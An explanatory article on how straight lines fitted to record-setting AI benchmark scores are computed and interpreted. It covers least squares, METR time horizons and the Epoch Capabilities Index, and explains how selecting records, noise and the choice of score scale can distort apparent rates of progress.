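# What straight trend lines through top AI benchmark scores show about the pace of progress

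## Benchmarks, top scores and how a line is fitted to them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks can be multiple-choice science questions, bugs in real software that a model has to fix, or mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Developers now release new models every few weeks, and many are tested on the same benchmarks. Analysts plot the scores against release dates. In one popular version of the plot, they include only scores that set a new record, fit a straight line to them, and report its slope as the pace of AI progress, either in points per year or as the number of months per doubling.

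The frontier is the best score that any tested model has reached by a given date. A strong model that nobody has run on the benchmark does not affect it. Plotted over time, the frontier is a staircase, and each step up comes from a record-setting model, which is one that scored above every earlier model when it came out. A category is a group of tasks or models with its own trend line, such as mathematics, coding, or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The slope of a line is the average change in score per unit of time, and its fitted range is the period between the first and last observations used in the fit.

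### What goes on the vertical axis

The horizontal axis is always time. The vertical axis varies, and a slope means little until one knows which scale it refers to.

The simplest measure is the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results and studies trends in them, describes the relationship between this score and capability as an S-curve. Very weak models all score zero, or 25% if they guess on questions with four answers, and very good models all score close to 100%. The percentage separates models only in the middle of the range, which they pass through quickly. A straight line can describe little beyond that middle stretch. If the best score on a benchmark climbs from 20% to 80% in two years, the slope is 30 percentage points a year, and extending the line another year gives an impossible score of 110%.

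A second scale measures tasks by how long they take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation METR, assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest, such as picking out which of four file names is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks in more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours, and AI models then tried each task about eight times. The researchers used the AI results to calculate each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

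The calculation runs as follows. For a model with horizon h and a task that takes people a time t, Kwa and colleagues set

p(success) = σ( (log h − log t) · β ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, log h − log t is zero and the chance of success is 50%, which matches the definition of the horizon. The parameter β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer, and the researchers estimate h and β together for each model. With β = 1 and natural logarithms, for example, a model has a one-in-three chance of success on a task twice as long as its horizon, and reaches 80% only on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured a gap of this size or somewhat larger, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

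The plot uses a logarithmic axis for horizons because they vary so widely. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, about 3,300 times as long. On an ordinary axis, the points for nearly every earlier model would lie along the bottom. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 2 seconds to 4 is as tall as the step from one hour to two.

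The remaining scale is an index, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, which is Epoch AI's single score per model, estimated from many benchmarks. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who wanted to compare models that had never sat the same test. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and looked for a set of numbers that would reproduce those scores as closely as possible. Each model m gets a capability C, each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

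score(m, b) = σ( α_b · (C_m − D_b) ).

This is the same S-curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and α determines how quickly the score changes on either side. (This α describes a single benchmark, not the slope of a trend over time.) Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates it with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index: WeirdML, which has models solve unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles. Raising a model's ECI from 140 to 150 increases its expected score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML (from 39% to 59%) and by 47 on ARC-AGI (from 25% to 72%), which has a steeper curve. The index exists partly to get around this problem. Because its benchmarks overlap in difficulty, newer and harder ones can still separate models after scores on the older ones have neared the maximum.

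The equation doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. Doubling every α and halving every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty. Someone therefore has to choose the scale, and Epoch AI does this by fixing the scores of two models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. The data determine all other values relative to those two. Epoch AI says that an ECI value has no meaning by itself, and neither does the absolute value of a slope, though two slopes on the index can be compared. Ho and colleagues, who used different units, put the frontier's pace at 0.55 units a year. The two anchor models are 0.84 units apart in their results and 20 points apart on the ECI, so the same pace is about 13 ECI points a year.

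Release dates play no part in estimating the index, so if ECI scores rise in a straight line over time, the straightness comes from the data, not the method. The index also assumes that one number can stand for a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues concede is, strictly speaking, false. Claude models did better than their index score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Such differences are a reason to score categories separately. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. Trend lines for coding and mathematics would therefore include different record-setting models.

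### Least squares

Suppose there are n record-setting models. Model number i came out at time tᵢ, counted in years from some starting date, and scored yᵢ. A straight line on the plot has the equation

y = a + bt,

where a is the height of the line at the starting date and b is its slope, the number that people quote. With two models there is exactly one such line. With more than two, no line will normally pass through all the points, and one needs a rule for choosing among lines that all miss.

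The usual rule looks at the vertical misses. The residual of a model is its actual score minus the height of the line on its release date:

eᵢ = yᵢ − (a + btᵢ).

A positive residual means the model scored above the line. Ordinary least squares (OLS) chooses the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared residuals, Σeᵢ². Squaring keeps misses above the line from cancelling misses below it. It also gives large misses more weight, since one miss of two points adds as much to the sum as four misses of one point.

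Finding the minimum is a short exercise in calculus. At the lowest value of the sum, its derivatives with respect to a and b are both zero. The first condition says that the residuals add up to zero, which forces the line through the point (t̄, ȳ), where t̄ is the average release date and ȳ the average score. The second says that the residuals still add up to zero after one multiplies each by its date, so that no upward or downward tilt remains in them. Solving the pair gives the standard formulas:

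b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

a = ȳ − b·t̄

The numerator multiplies each model's distance from the average date by its distance from the average score, then adds up the results. Early models with low scores contribute positive amounts (a negative times a negative), as do late models with high scores. The denominator measures how widely the dates are spread. The numerator is in years times points and the denominator is in years squared, so b is in points per year.

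Two more quantities usually travel with a slope. R-squared compares the scatter around the line with the scatter around a flat line at the average score:

R² = 1 − Σeᵢ² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

It is 1 when every point lies on the line and 0 when the fitted line does no better than the flat one. The standard error of the slope estimates how much b would wobble if one could draw a fresh set of points with the same dates and the same sort of scatter:

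SE(b) = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)², where s² = Σeᵢ² / (n − 2).

Here s is the typical size of a residual. The divisor is n − 2 because the fit has already used the data to estimate two numbers, a and b. The slope is estimated precisely when the points lie close to the line and the dates are spread widely, and a long range of dates can make up for a good deal of noise.

### From a slope to a doubling time

Nothing in these formulas changes when the vertical axis is logarithmic, except that y is now the logarithm of something. Kwa and colleagues fitted exactly this kind of line, with the logarithm of the time horizon as y and the release date as t. Undoing the logarithm shows what the slope means. If

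ln h = a + bt, then h = e^a · e^(bt),

and the horizon grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. It has doubled after a time T for which e^(bT) = 2. Taking logarithms once more gives

T = ln 2 / b ≈ 0.693 / b.

With base-2 logarithms it is simpler still, because each unit up the axis is one doubling and T is just 1/b.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. This implies a slope of 0.693/207, or about 0.0033 per day and 1.22 per year. Since e^1.22 is roughly 3.4, horizons grew about 3.4-fold each year. They also resampled their tasks and runs 10,000 times and refitted the line each time; 95% of the doubling times fell between 166 and 240 days, equivalent to yearly growth of 4.6-fold to 2.9-fold. At the end of their data, o3 lay well above the line, and they suspected that the trend had already sped up by then.

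Residuals on a log scale also represent ratios. A residual of 0.69 means that a model's horizon was twice what the line gives for its date, whether the line gives two seconds or two hours. Least squares treats those two misses as equally bad, although one is two seconds and the other is two hours.

An index slope can also be converted to a doubling time, given a formula linking the index to horizons. Ho and colleagues estimated from models with both kinds of score that the horizon is proportional to e^(3.69·C), where C is the index score in their original units. At 0.55 units a year, the natural logarithm of the horizon rises by 3.69 × 0.55, or 2.03, each year. Dividing 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, by 2.03 gives a doubling time of 0.34 years, or about four months. A footnote in the paper also gives four months, but the main text has "around 5 months". Errors of this size are easy to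 miss, so it is worth redoing the division whenever a source gives both the slope and the doubling time.

### A fit to thirteen models

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a table with all the data the formulas need. It covers models from the start of 2023 onwards, split into reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. Up to the release of GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, Epoch counted a model as non-reasoning unless it was on a list of seven exceptions. After that date it counted every model as reasoning. Epoch then kept only the models that held the record on release. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day, but only o1-mini is in the fit, because it scored 136.64 and o1-preview scored 135.77.

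Thirteen reasoning models pass this filter. The first, second and fourth columns below come from Epoch. The rest comes from applying the least-squares formulas to those columns, with time measured in years from the release of o1-mini.

| Model | Released | t (years) | ECI | Height of line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 0.00 | 136.64 | 137.30 | −0.66 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 0.26 | 142.67 | 141.02 | +1.65 |
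| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 0.55 | 144.63 | 145.06 | −0.43 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 0.59 | 147.06 | 145.68 | +1.38 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 0.74 | 147.51 | 147.82 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 0.90 | 150.00 | 150.07 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 1.07 | 150.29 | 152.44 | −2.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 1.18 | 153.06 | 154.07 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 1.25 | 155.07 | 154.96 | +0.11 |
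| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 1.40 | 156.22 | 157.14 | −0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 1.48 | 158.55 | 158.23 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 1.61 | 161.71 | 160.13 | +1.58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 1.74 | 162.48 | 161.95 | +0.53 |

The average release date is 0.982 years after o1-mini, in early September 2025, and the average score is 151.22. To see how one model enters the sum, take o1-mini. It came out 0.982 years before the average date and scored 14.58 points below the average, so it adds 0.982 × 14.58, or 14.3, to the upper half of the fraction. The 13 contributions together come to 48.06. The squared distances from the average date come to 3.388. Then

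b = 48.06 / 3.388 ≈ 14.2 points a year

a = 151.22 − 14.18 × 0.982 ≈ 137.3

Epoch's own figure is 14 points a year. Its table also gives the trend line's value for each week. Seven of those dates match release dates in the table above, and on all seven the two calculations agree to two decimal places.

The squared residuals add up to 14.7, and the squared distances of the scores from their average add up to 696.3, so R-squared is 1 − 14.7/696.3, or about 0.98. The typical residual s is the square root of 14.7/11, or 1.16 points. Dividing s by the square root of 3.388 gives a standard error of about 0.6 points a year.

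An R-squared of 0.98 means that a straight line through time accounts for nearly all of the variation in these 13 scores. But any series that rises fairly steadily will produce a high value, and a series made only of records can only rise. Having few points also tends to raise R-squared, which is always 1 with two points. When Ho and colleagues tried to predict time horizons from individual benchmarks, FrontierMath reached an R-squared of 0.97, but they discounted the result because only about ten models had both scores.

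The slope's standard error of 0.6 points a year gives a 95% range of roughly 12.8 to 15.6. The formula for the standard error assumes that the residuals are independent, and these may not be. Five of the six models from June 2025 to February 2026 lie below the line, and the next three all lie above it. When neighbouring residuals are similar like this, the formula tends to understate the uncertainty in the slope. It also treats each score as exact, although Epoch gives o1-mini a 90% interval from 132.97 to 138.02. Epoch accounts for the uncertainty in the scores by recalculating the whole index 500 times on resampled data, refitting the line each time, and taking its interval for the slope from the spread of the 500 results.

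### Why not just use the first and last points?

A quicker way to estimate the rate is to use only two scores. Between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, the record rose by 25.84 points in 635 days, or 14.9 points a year, compared with a least-squares slope of 14.2. The two-score rate is higher because o1-mini lies 0.66 points below the fitted line and Claude Fable 5 lies 0.53 above it. A straight line between them therefore rises 1.18 points more than the fitted line over 1.74 years, which accounts for the difference of 0.7 points a year.

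This happens because the two methods weight the models differently. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and each pair has its own slope. The least-squares slope is a weighted average of all 78, with each pair weighted by the square of the time between its two releases. The pair made up of the first and last models has the largest weight, but only about 7% of the total. The quick method uses only that pair, so the 11 models in between have no effect on its slope.

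The quick method therefore depends on only two scores. If o1-mini's true score were at the bottom of its interval, 132.97, and everything else were unchanged, the first-to-last rate would rise from 14.9 to 17.0 points a year, and the least-squares slope would rise from 14.2 to 15.2. Starting the series one model later, at o1, would lower the first-to-last rate to 13.4 but the fitted slope only to 13.9. Least squares is steadier, but the models near the ends still affect it most. Raising o1-mini's score by one point would lower the fitted slope by 0.29 points a year, while doing the same to GPT-5, which was released close to the average date, would lower it by 0.02.

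### What the slope is

The figure of 14.2 points a year is an average over the 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026, and the top score rarely rose at that rate. It rose at under 2 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro, but at over 55 points a year from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3, which came out 16 days later.

It is also an average for only these 13 models. Well over a hundred models in Epoch's table were left out because they did not set a record. The table's record-setting non-reasoning models have a separate line, with a slope of only 6.

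A point on the index is one twentieth of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, as Epoch's statistical model estimated it from the benchmarks it had at the time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November 2026 that Epoch had changed how it calculates the index, which shifted the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about a point on average. By then GPT-6 Astra, at 166 in Lee's account, stood at 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a new record of 174. Raising every score by the same amount would change a but not b. Uneven shifts and new records do change b, so refitting the line to the current table will probably give a value somewhat different from 14.2.

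## How counting only record scores shapes the line

Epoch AI's table lists 117 reasoning models, but only the 13 that set records affect the slope of its line. Counting only records gives the line some features that would appear no matter how capable the models were.

### A series that can only rise

A line through record scores always slopes upward, because each record is higher than the one before it. If developers released only weaker models for a year, the line would not move. Only the line's steepness, not the fact that it rises, can therefore be evidence of progress.

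A high R-squared doesn't even require a steady rise. Suppose 13 models are released at equal intervals. The first seven score about 140, each slightly higher than the one before, and the other six score about 160. The scores are nearly flat except for one jump, but a straight line through them still has an R-squared of 0.75.

The general problem is old in economics, where many series drift in one direction for years. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step up or down. When they fitted a line predicting one walk from the other, the relationship was statistically significant by the standard test in about three-quarters of 100 trials. The average R-squared was 0.26 with one unrelated series as the predictor and 0.59 with five.

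Benchmark trend lines use time as the predictor, a case Nelson and Kang (1983) studied in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*. They found that regressing a random walk with no trend on time gives an R-squared of around 0.44, however long the series is. Giles (2015) notes in *Illustrating Spurious Regressions* that a larger sample makes the problem with this kind of regression worse. Unlike a random walk, a series of record scores can never fall.

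Granger and Newbold's warning sign is a high R-squared together with a low Durbin–Watson statistic, which compares each residual with the one before it:

d = Σ(eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁)² / Σeᵢ²

When neighbouring residuals are unrelated, d is close to 2. When they are nearly the same, their differences are tiny and d approaches 0. The worst published example Granger and Newbold had met combined an R-squared of 0.99 with a d of 0.093. For the 13 reasoning models, the squared differences add up to 28.0 and the squared residuals to 14.7, so d is a reassuring 1.9. The run of low residuals from mid-2025 to early 2026 suggests some dependence, but the first five residuals alternate between negative and positive, and the two patterns roughly cancel in the sum. With so few points, d could easily miss moderate dependence.

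Granger and Newbold also recommended repeating any such analysis on the changes from one observation to the next. They cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and on government and other spending. Its R-squared, corrected for the number of predictors, fell from 0.99 to −0.03 when the analyst switched from levels to changes. This check works less well on records, because each record is by definition higher than the last. It is more useful to look at models that were not selected for setting a record.

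### More attempts, higher records

Imagine that AI models have stopped improving, and each new model's score is a random draw from the same bell curve. The best score so far will still go up from time to time. For the highest of n draws to equal x, one draw has to land on x and the other n − 1 have to fall below it. The expected maximum, in standard deviations above the mean, is therefore

E(max) = n ∫ x · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

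where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x, and the integral runs over all values of x. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general version of this formula, which also covers the second-highest draw, the third-highest and so on.

Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives the expected distance between the lowest and highest draws as 3.078 standard deviations for 10 draws and 5.015 for 100. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the expected maximum is half that distance above the mean, or 1.54 standard deviations for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. A field that produces 100 models will therefore have, on average, a best score almost one standard deviation higher than an equally skilled field that produces 10. The gains shrink as the number of draws grows. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected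 Maximum* plots the expected maximum for 2 to 300 draws, and the curve is almost logarithmic.

Over a short stretch, a logarithmic curve can look like a straight line. A table from the University of Washington gives the expected maximum for each number of draws from 2 to 14, rising from 0.56 to 1.70 standard deviations. (Its entry for three draws has a misprint, .346 for .846.) A least-squares line through these 13 values, the same number as in the reasoning-model fit, has an R-squared of 0.90. Each value is an average over many hypothetical histories, and a single history would be more jagged. Still, record scores could fit a straight line with an R-squared of 0.90 even if the field were not improving.

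Luck alone produces records less and less often, however. *Extremes and Records*, a 2019 text on the statistics of records, derives the rate from a symmetry: if all draws come from the same distribution, the latest of n draws is as likely as any other to be the highest, so its chance of setting a record is 1/n. The expected number of records in N draws is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58.

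For the 117 reasoning models in Epoch AI's table, this comes to 5.3 records. The table has 13.

The figures below use the same table to estimate roughly how much the number of attempts matters. They are calculated from the scores of all models released between 12 June and 13 August in two successive years.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models released | 12 | 20 |
| Average ECI | 142.7 | 154.7 |
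| Median ECI | 141.1 | 155.2 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Record on 13 August | 150.00 | 162.48 |

The average score across releases rose by 12.1 points in a year, and the record rose by 12.5. The median model of summer 2026 scored about as high as the record-setting model of December 2025. If the only change had been the increase from 12 releases to 20, the expected top score would have risen by 0.24 standard deviations, or about one point. On this estimate, the larger number of releases explains less than a tenth of the rise in the record.

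The estimate is crude. Several of the models in each window came from the same developer, so they are not independent draws, and the mix of small and large models differs between the years. The table also leaves out models with too few benchmark scores, and outsiders can't count the versions that a developer trained and discarded before choosing one to release. But the number of attempts could explain most of the slope only if there were far more of them than the table suggests and ordinary releases were not improving, and ordinary releases are improving.

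### Waiting for the next record

Records also arrive irregularly. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) gathered more than 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconducting materials, programming contests and Formula 1 lap speeds. The AI portion covers 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms. In every domain, records came in bursts, and most attempts fell within a few long stretches without a record. Waiting times had a heavy tail, meaning extremely long waits were much more common than if each attempt had the same fixed chance of success.

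The waits were also related to each other. The longer a task had gone without a record, the less likely it was to get one soon. Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which most new solutions alter one component of the current best and a few start from scratch. A successful alteration opens the next component to improvement, so records cluster. Once every component is good, both kinds of attempt usually fail. If records came from luck alone, their number would grow with the logarithm of the number of attempts. In the data it grew faster than that, but more slowly than in proportion to the number of attempts. Because early bursts and stalls affect what comes later, tasks in the same domain drifted far apart, and Yin and Wang conclude that progress is somewhat predictable in the short run but very unpredictable in the long run.

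A line fitted to record scores keeps the same slope during a wait for a new record, because no point is added. Once a new record is set, the wait becomes the horizontal distance between two points, which makes the line less steep.

Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.48 on 9 June 2026. Epoch AI's table lists 20 more releases up to 13 August, and none beat it. Claude Opus 5 came closest, with 161.59. By 13 August the fitted line, extended to that date, had reached 164.48, two points above the record. Refitting the line that day would have used the same 13 data points as on 9 June and given the same slope of 14.2 points a year.

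The gap had lasted 65 days by 13 August, less than the 96 days between o1-mini and o1 or the 104 days between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it was the longest in the series when counted in attempts, as Yin and Wang do. The previous longest run of releases without a record was 12, in March and April 2026. New models ended the gap in September.

Fitting the line to the best score available on each day is one way to make the waits between records count. The period from 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026 has 636 daily values, most of them the same as the day before. A least-squares fit to those values has a slope of 14.7 points a year, slightly steeper than the line through the records. It is steeper because the low scores of o1-mini and o1 remained the best for 200 of the 636 days, which pulls down the early part of the line.

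Adding the days up to 13 August lowers the daily slope only from 14.7 to 14.6 points a year, because two months is short compared with the rest of the series. But if no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 for a full year, the daily slope would have fallen to 10.8, while the slope fitted only to record scores would have stayed at 14.2.

The daily fit seriously understates the uncertainty in its slope. Its R-squared is 0.97 and its Durbin–Watson statistic is 0.08, slightly worse than the extreme case in Granger and Newbold's paper. The usual formula gives the slope a standard error of 0.1 points a year, compared with 0.6 for the fit to records, but copying 13 scores into 636 rows adds no information about how fast models are improving. The daily slope is useful for checking whether a drought matters, but its standard error should be ignored.

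### Noisy scores at the top

The top ECI scores in Epoch AI's table have 90% intervals that extend about 3 points either way, though the discussion so far has treated the scores as exact. Claude Fable 5's interval runs from 159.33 to 165.76. Ten of the 12 increases from one reasoning-model record to the next were smaller than 3 points, and the increase from GPT-5.5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 was only 0.77.

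So it is uncertain which model holds the record. By 13 August 2026, four models had scores between 161 and 162.5: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A modest error in one score could put Claude Opus 5 ahead of Claude Fable 5, which would add a record in late July and change the summer gap. The intervals somewhat overstate this uncertainty. Because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, part of the error probably raises or lowers the leading models' scores together, without changing their order.

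Noise also makes the record too high on average. The model with the highest measured score is probably a good model that also got lucky on the test. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates the effect with programs that try to predict 20 flips of a fair coin. The chance that a given program gets at least 18 right is 0.0002. If 1,000 programs try independently, the chance that at least one will is 0.18, and the developer of that program might believe it can predict coin flips.

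They then simulated a more realistic benchmark. When 1,000 models each have a true accuracy of 90% and take a 3,000-item test, the expected best score is 91.7%. It rises to 92.9% with 1,000 items and falls to 91.0% with 10,000, because luck affects scores less on a longer test. The bias is also smaller when models differ in ability, since the weaker ones are unlikely to come first, and when models tend to make the same mistakes. With both features included, the expected best score was 91.0%, while the best model's true accuracy was 90%.

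The winning entry in a contest to predict obesity risk, which had 3,558 teams, scored 91.2% accuracy. Møllersen and Holsbø estimated the true accuracy of the best entry at 90.5%. They also calculated that a new model can be significantly better than 1,000 equally accurate rivals and still have only a 10% chance of beating the luckiest rival's score. So a lucky record can keep a better model out of a series of record scores.

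A simple calculation suggests how large the bias could be for the ECI. Suppose the four leading models were equally capable and their errors were independent and normally distributed. An interval of 3 points either way corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and the expected maximum of four draws is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The top score would then be almost 2 points too high on average. Real differences between the models, or errors they share, would reduce this figure.

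A constant bias would raise the whole line without changing its slope, so the bias affects the slope only if it grows or shrinks over time. It may have grown, because the 90% interval widened from 3.6 points for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5. Part of the widening occurs because the scale fixes GPT-5's score at 150 and uncertainty increases with distance from the fixed scores. A bias that grew steadily by one point between September 2024 and June 2026 would add about 0.6 points a year to the slope, which is as large as the slope's standard error.

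### When the best score is the right one to use

People who ask what AI can do usually want to know about the best system available, and for them the frontier is still the right thing to measure. The average release matters little to a company choosing a model for difficult work, or to a government worried about what someone could do with the most capable model.

The reply answers the objection about attempts well. If a hundred training runs produce one unusually capable model by luck, people can use that model, and it will still be unusually capable next month. Luck on a test doesn't carry over to a new test. Møllersen and Holsbø make the same distinction when they define the state of the art as the true performance of the best model and treat the highest observed score as a biased estimate of it. Someone interested in the best available system should correct for noise but has no reason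 to correct for the number of attempts. Correcting for attempts matters to someone who uses the slope to measure how quickly developers are getting better at building models.

Even for the first purpose, the staircase is better than the line. On 13 August 2026, the best measured score was 162.48, while the line was at 164.48, a score no released model had reached. The 2-point difference equals about seven weeks of progress at 14.2 points a year.

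## What a point on the score scale is worth

Converting a gap of 2 ECI points into seven weeks of progress assumes that every point on the index stands for the same amount of improvement. Any claim that progress has sped up or slowed down assumes this too. If a point takes more improvement to gain in some parts of the scale than in others, the trend line can bend while models improve steadily, or stay straight while their rate of improvement changes.

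### The argument about the vertical axis

Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that most benchmark scores can't support statements of this kind. The argument has three premises:

1. A slope compares the sizes of score gains. To say that progress was faster this year than last year is to say that scores rose by more in the same amount of time.
2. This comparison applies to ability only if equal gains in score are equal gains in ability.
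3. Most benchmarks give no reason to expect that. Their designers collect varied tasks and report the fraction solved, and the choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others.

So slopes on most benchmarks don't measure how fast ability is growing. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks at five levels of difficulty, with 60 tasks at the middle level and 10 at each of the others. If models master one more level each year, their scores are 10, 20, 80, 90 and 100. On a plot, this looks like a breakthrough in the third year followed by a slump. With 20 tasks at each level, the same models would have scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which is a straight line.

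The first premise is just the definition of a slope, and the second is hard to dispute. The third is an empirical claim, and Lizka doesn't know how distorted existing benchmarks are. The post's evidence is an impression that jumps and plateaus on different benchmarks don't happen at the same time. The toy example also assumes that the five levels are equally far apart. Nobody can check this for real problems, because there is no unit of mathematical ability that is independent of tests.

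Lizka's main example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 mathematics problems that are hard for people. A jump of 20 percentage points means a model solved 60 more problems. The model may have become much better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems required. The score is the same either way, so finding out requires looking at the problems. It can even be unclear which of two models is better, if one solves more of the ordinary problems and the other solves more of the hardest tier.

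Despite this argument, benchmark scores can still rank models roughly, show when a model first did something, and show how long one developer took to match another. Stretching the vertical axis changes the points' heights but not their dates, so if one developer reached another's score eight months later, that remains true on any scale that keeps the models in the same order.

Lizka is also less worried about measures with natural units, such as the profit an AI agent makes or METR's time horizons, and about carefully sampled sets of tasks, such as GDPval. GDPval is meant to cover a representative sample of knowledge work, and its judges compare the AI's output with a person's without knowing which is which.

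### Does an index solve the problem?

Lizka is sceptical that combining many benchmarks would cancel out their distortions. Benchmark designers respond to similar pressures, so 20 benchmarks that show the same trend may provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones.

The ECI's formula uses the same S-curve for every benchmark, apart from shifting and stretching it, and the shape of that curve determines how large a gain in score counts as a point of capability. The logistic curve σ is the usual choice, but the cumulative normal curve is also standard and looks almost the same in the middle, though it differs near the top. Going from 95% to 99% on a benchmark counts as 66% more progress than going from 50% to 73% with the logistic curve, but only 11% more with the normal curve. Epoch AI's statement that slopes on the index can be compared therefore depends on the logistic curve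 being at least close to right for the scores that matter.

The straightness of the ECI trend is weak evidence that the scale is sound. Numbering the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's table from 1 to 13 in order of release, ignoring their scores, treats every record as an equal step, however large or small the improvement was. A least-squares line through these numbers still has an R-squared of 0.98, the same as the line through the real scores.

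One reply to the whole argument is that a straight trend line may still predict well, even if making it straight required rescaling the axis. If the index has risen by about 14 points a year for two years, 14 points may be a good guess for next year's increase, whatever a point is worth.

This reply seems right but limited. A predicted score can be checked against the actual score without assuming that every point represents an equal gain in ability. But people who quote a slope as the speed of AI progress mean more than that the ECI will keep rising. The reply also works only where past scores constrain the scale, because the scale could be stretched in many ways that keep the existing points on a straight line but differ above the highest score any model has reached.

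### An example in which the scale decides

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. The best score on it was 84.6% on 12 February 2026, 92.5% on 9 July and 95.0% on 3 September. OpenAI reported the last score itself.

In percentage points, progress slowed. The record rose 7.9 points in the first 147 days, about 1.6 a month, and 2.5 points in the next 56 days, about 1.4 a month.

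But a model at 92.5% has only 7.5 points left to gain, and it may be fairer to ask how quickly the remaining errors are disappearing. Log-odds are one way of doing this. The odds of a correct answer are the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. A score of 100% has no finite value because its odds are infinite. Converting a score to log-odds reverses the S-curve σ, so under the ECI's formula, the log-odds of a benchmark score rise linearly with capability.

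| Date in 2026 | Score | Odds | Log-odds | Points a month since previous date | Log-odds a day since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | 84.6% | 5.5 to 1 | 1.70 | | |
| 9 July | 92.5% | 12.3 to 1 | 2.51 | 1.6 | 0.0055 |
| 3 September | 95.0% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 | 1.4 | 0.0077 |

In log-odds, progress sped up by 40%. The scores and dates are the same, and only the scale has changed.

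Three scores are far too few to settle which description is better, and the log-odds result is fragile. The two scales disagree only because the September score fell in a window about one percentage point wide. At 94.3% or lower, the second period would have been slower on both scales, and above 95.5% it would have been faster on both. OpenAI may also have tested its model under slightly different conditions from those used for the earlier models.

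Each task changes the log-odds more near the top of the scale. On a test with 100 tasks, going from 50 correct answers to 51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 95 to 96 adds 0.23, almost six times as much. Faulty tasks increase this sensitivity. Suppose that 3% of the puzzles have wrong answer keys, so that a perfect model would score 97%. If we measure the odds against that maximum instead of 100%, progress in the second period is twice as fast as in the first, rather than 40% faster. Someone who prefers log-odds therefore needs to know how many tasks are faulty, and nobody knows the exact number for most benchmarks.

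### Ceilings and curves

The ceiling of a benchmark is the region near its top score, where it can no longer register improvement. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses the standard deviation of scores among models released at about the same time to measure how well a benchmark separates them. As the standard deviation shrinks towards zero, the benchmark becomes useless for comparing those models. The paper places this region above 90%.

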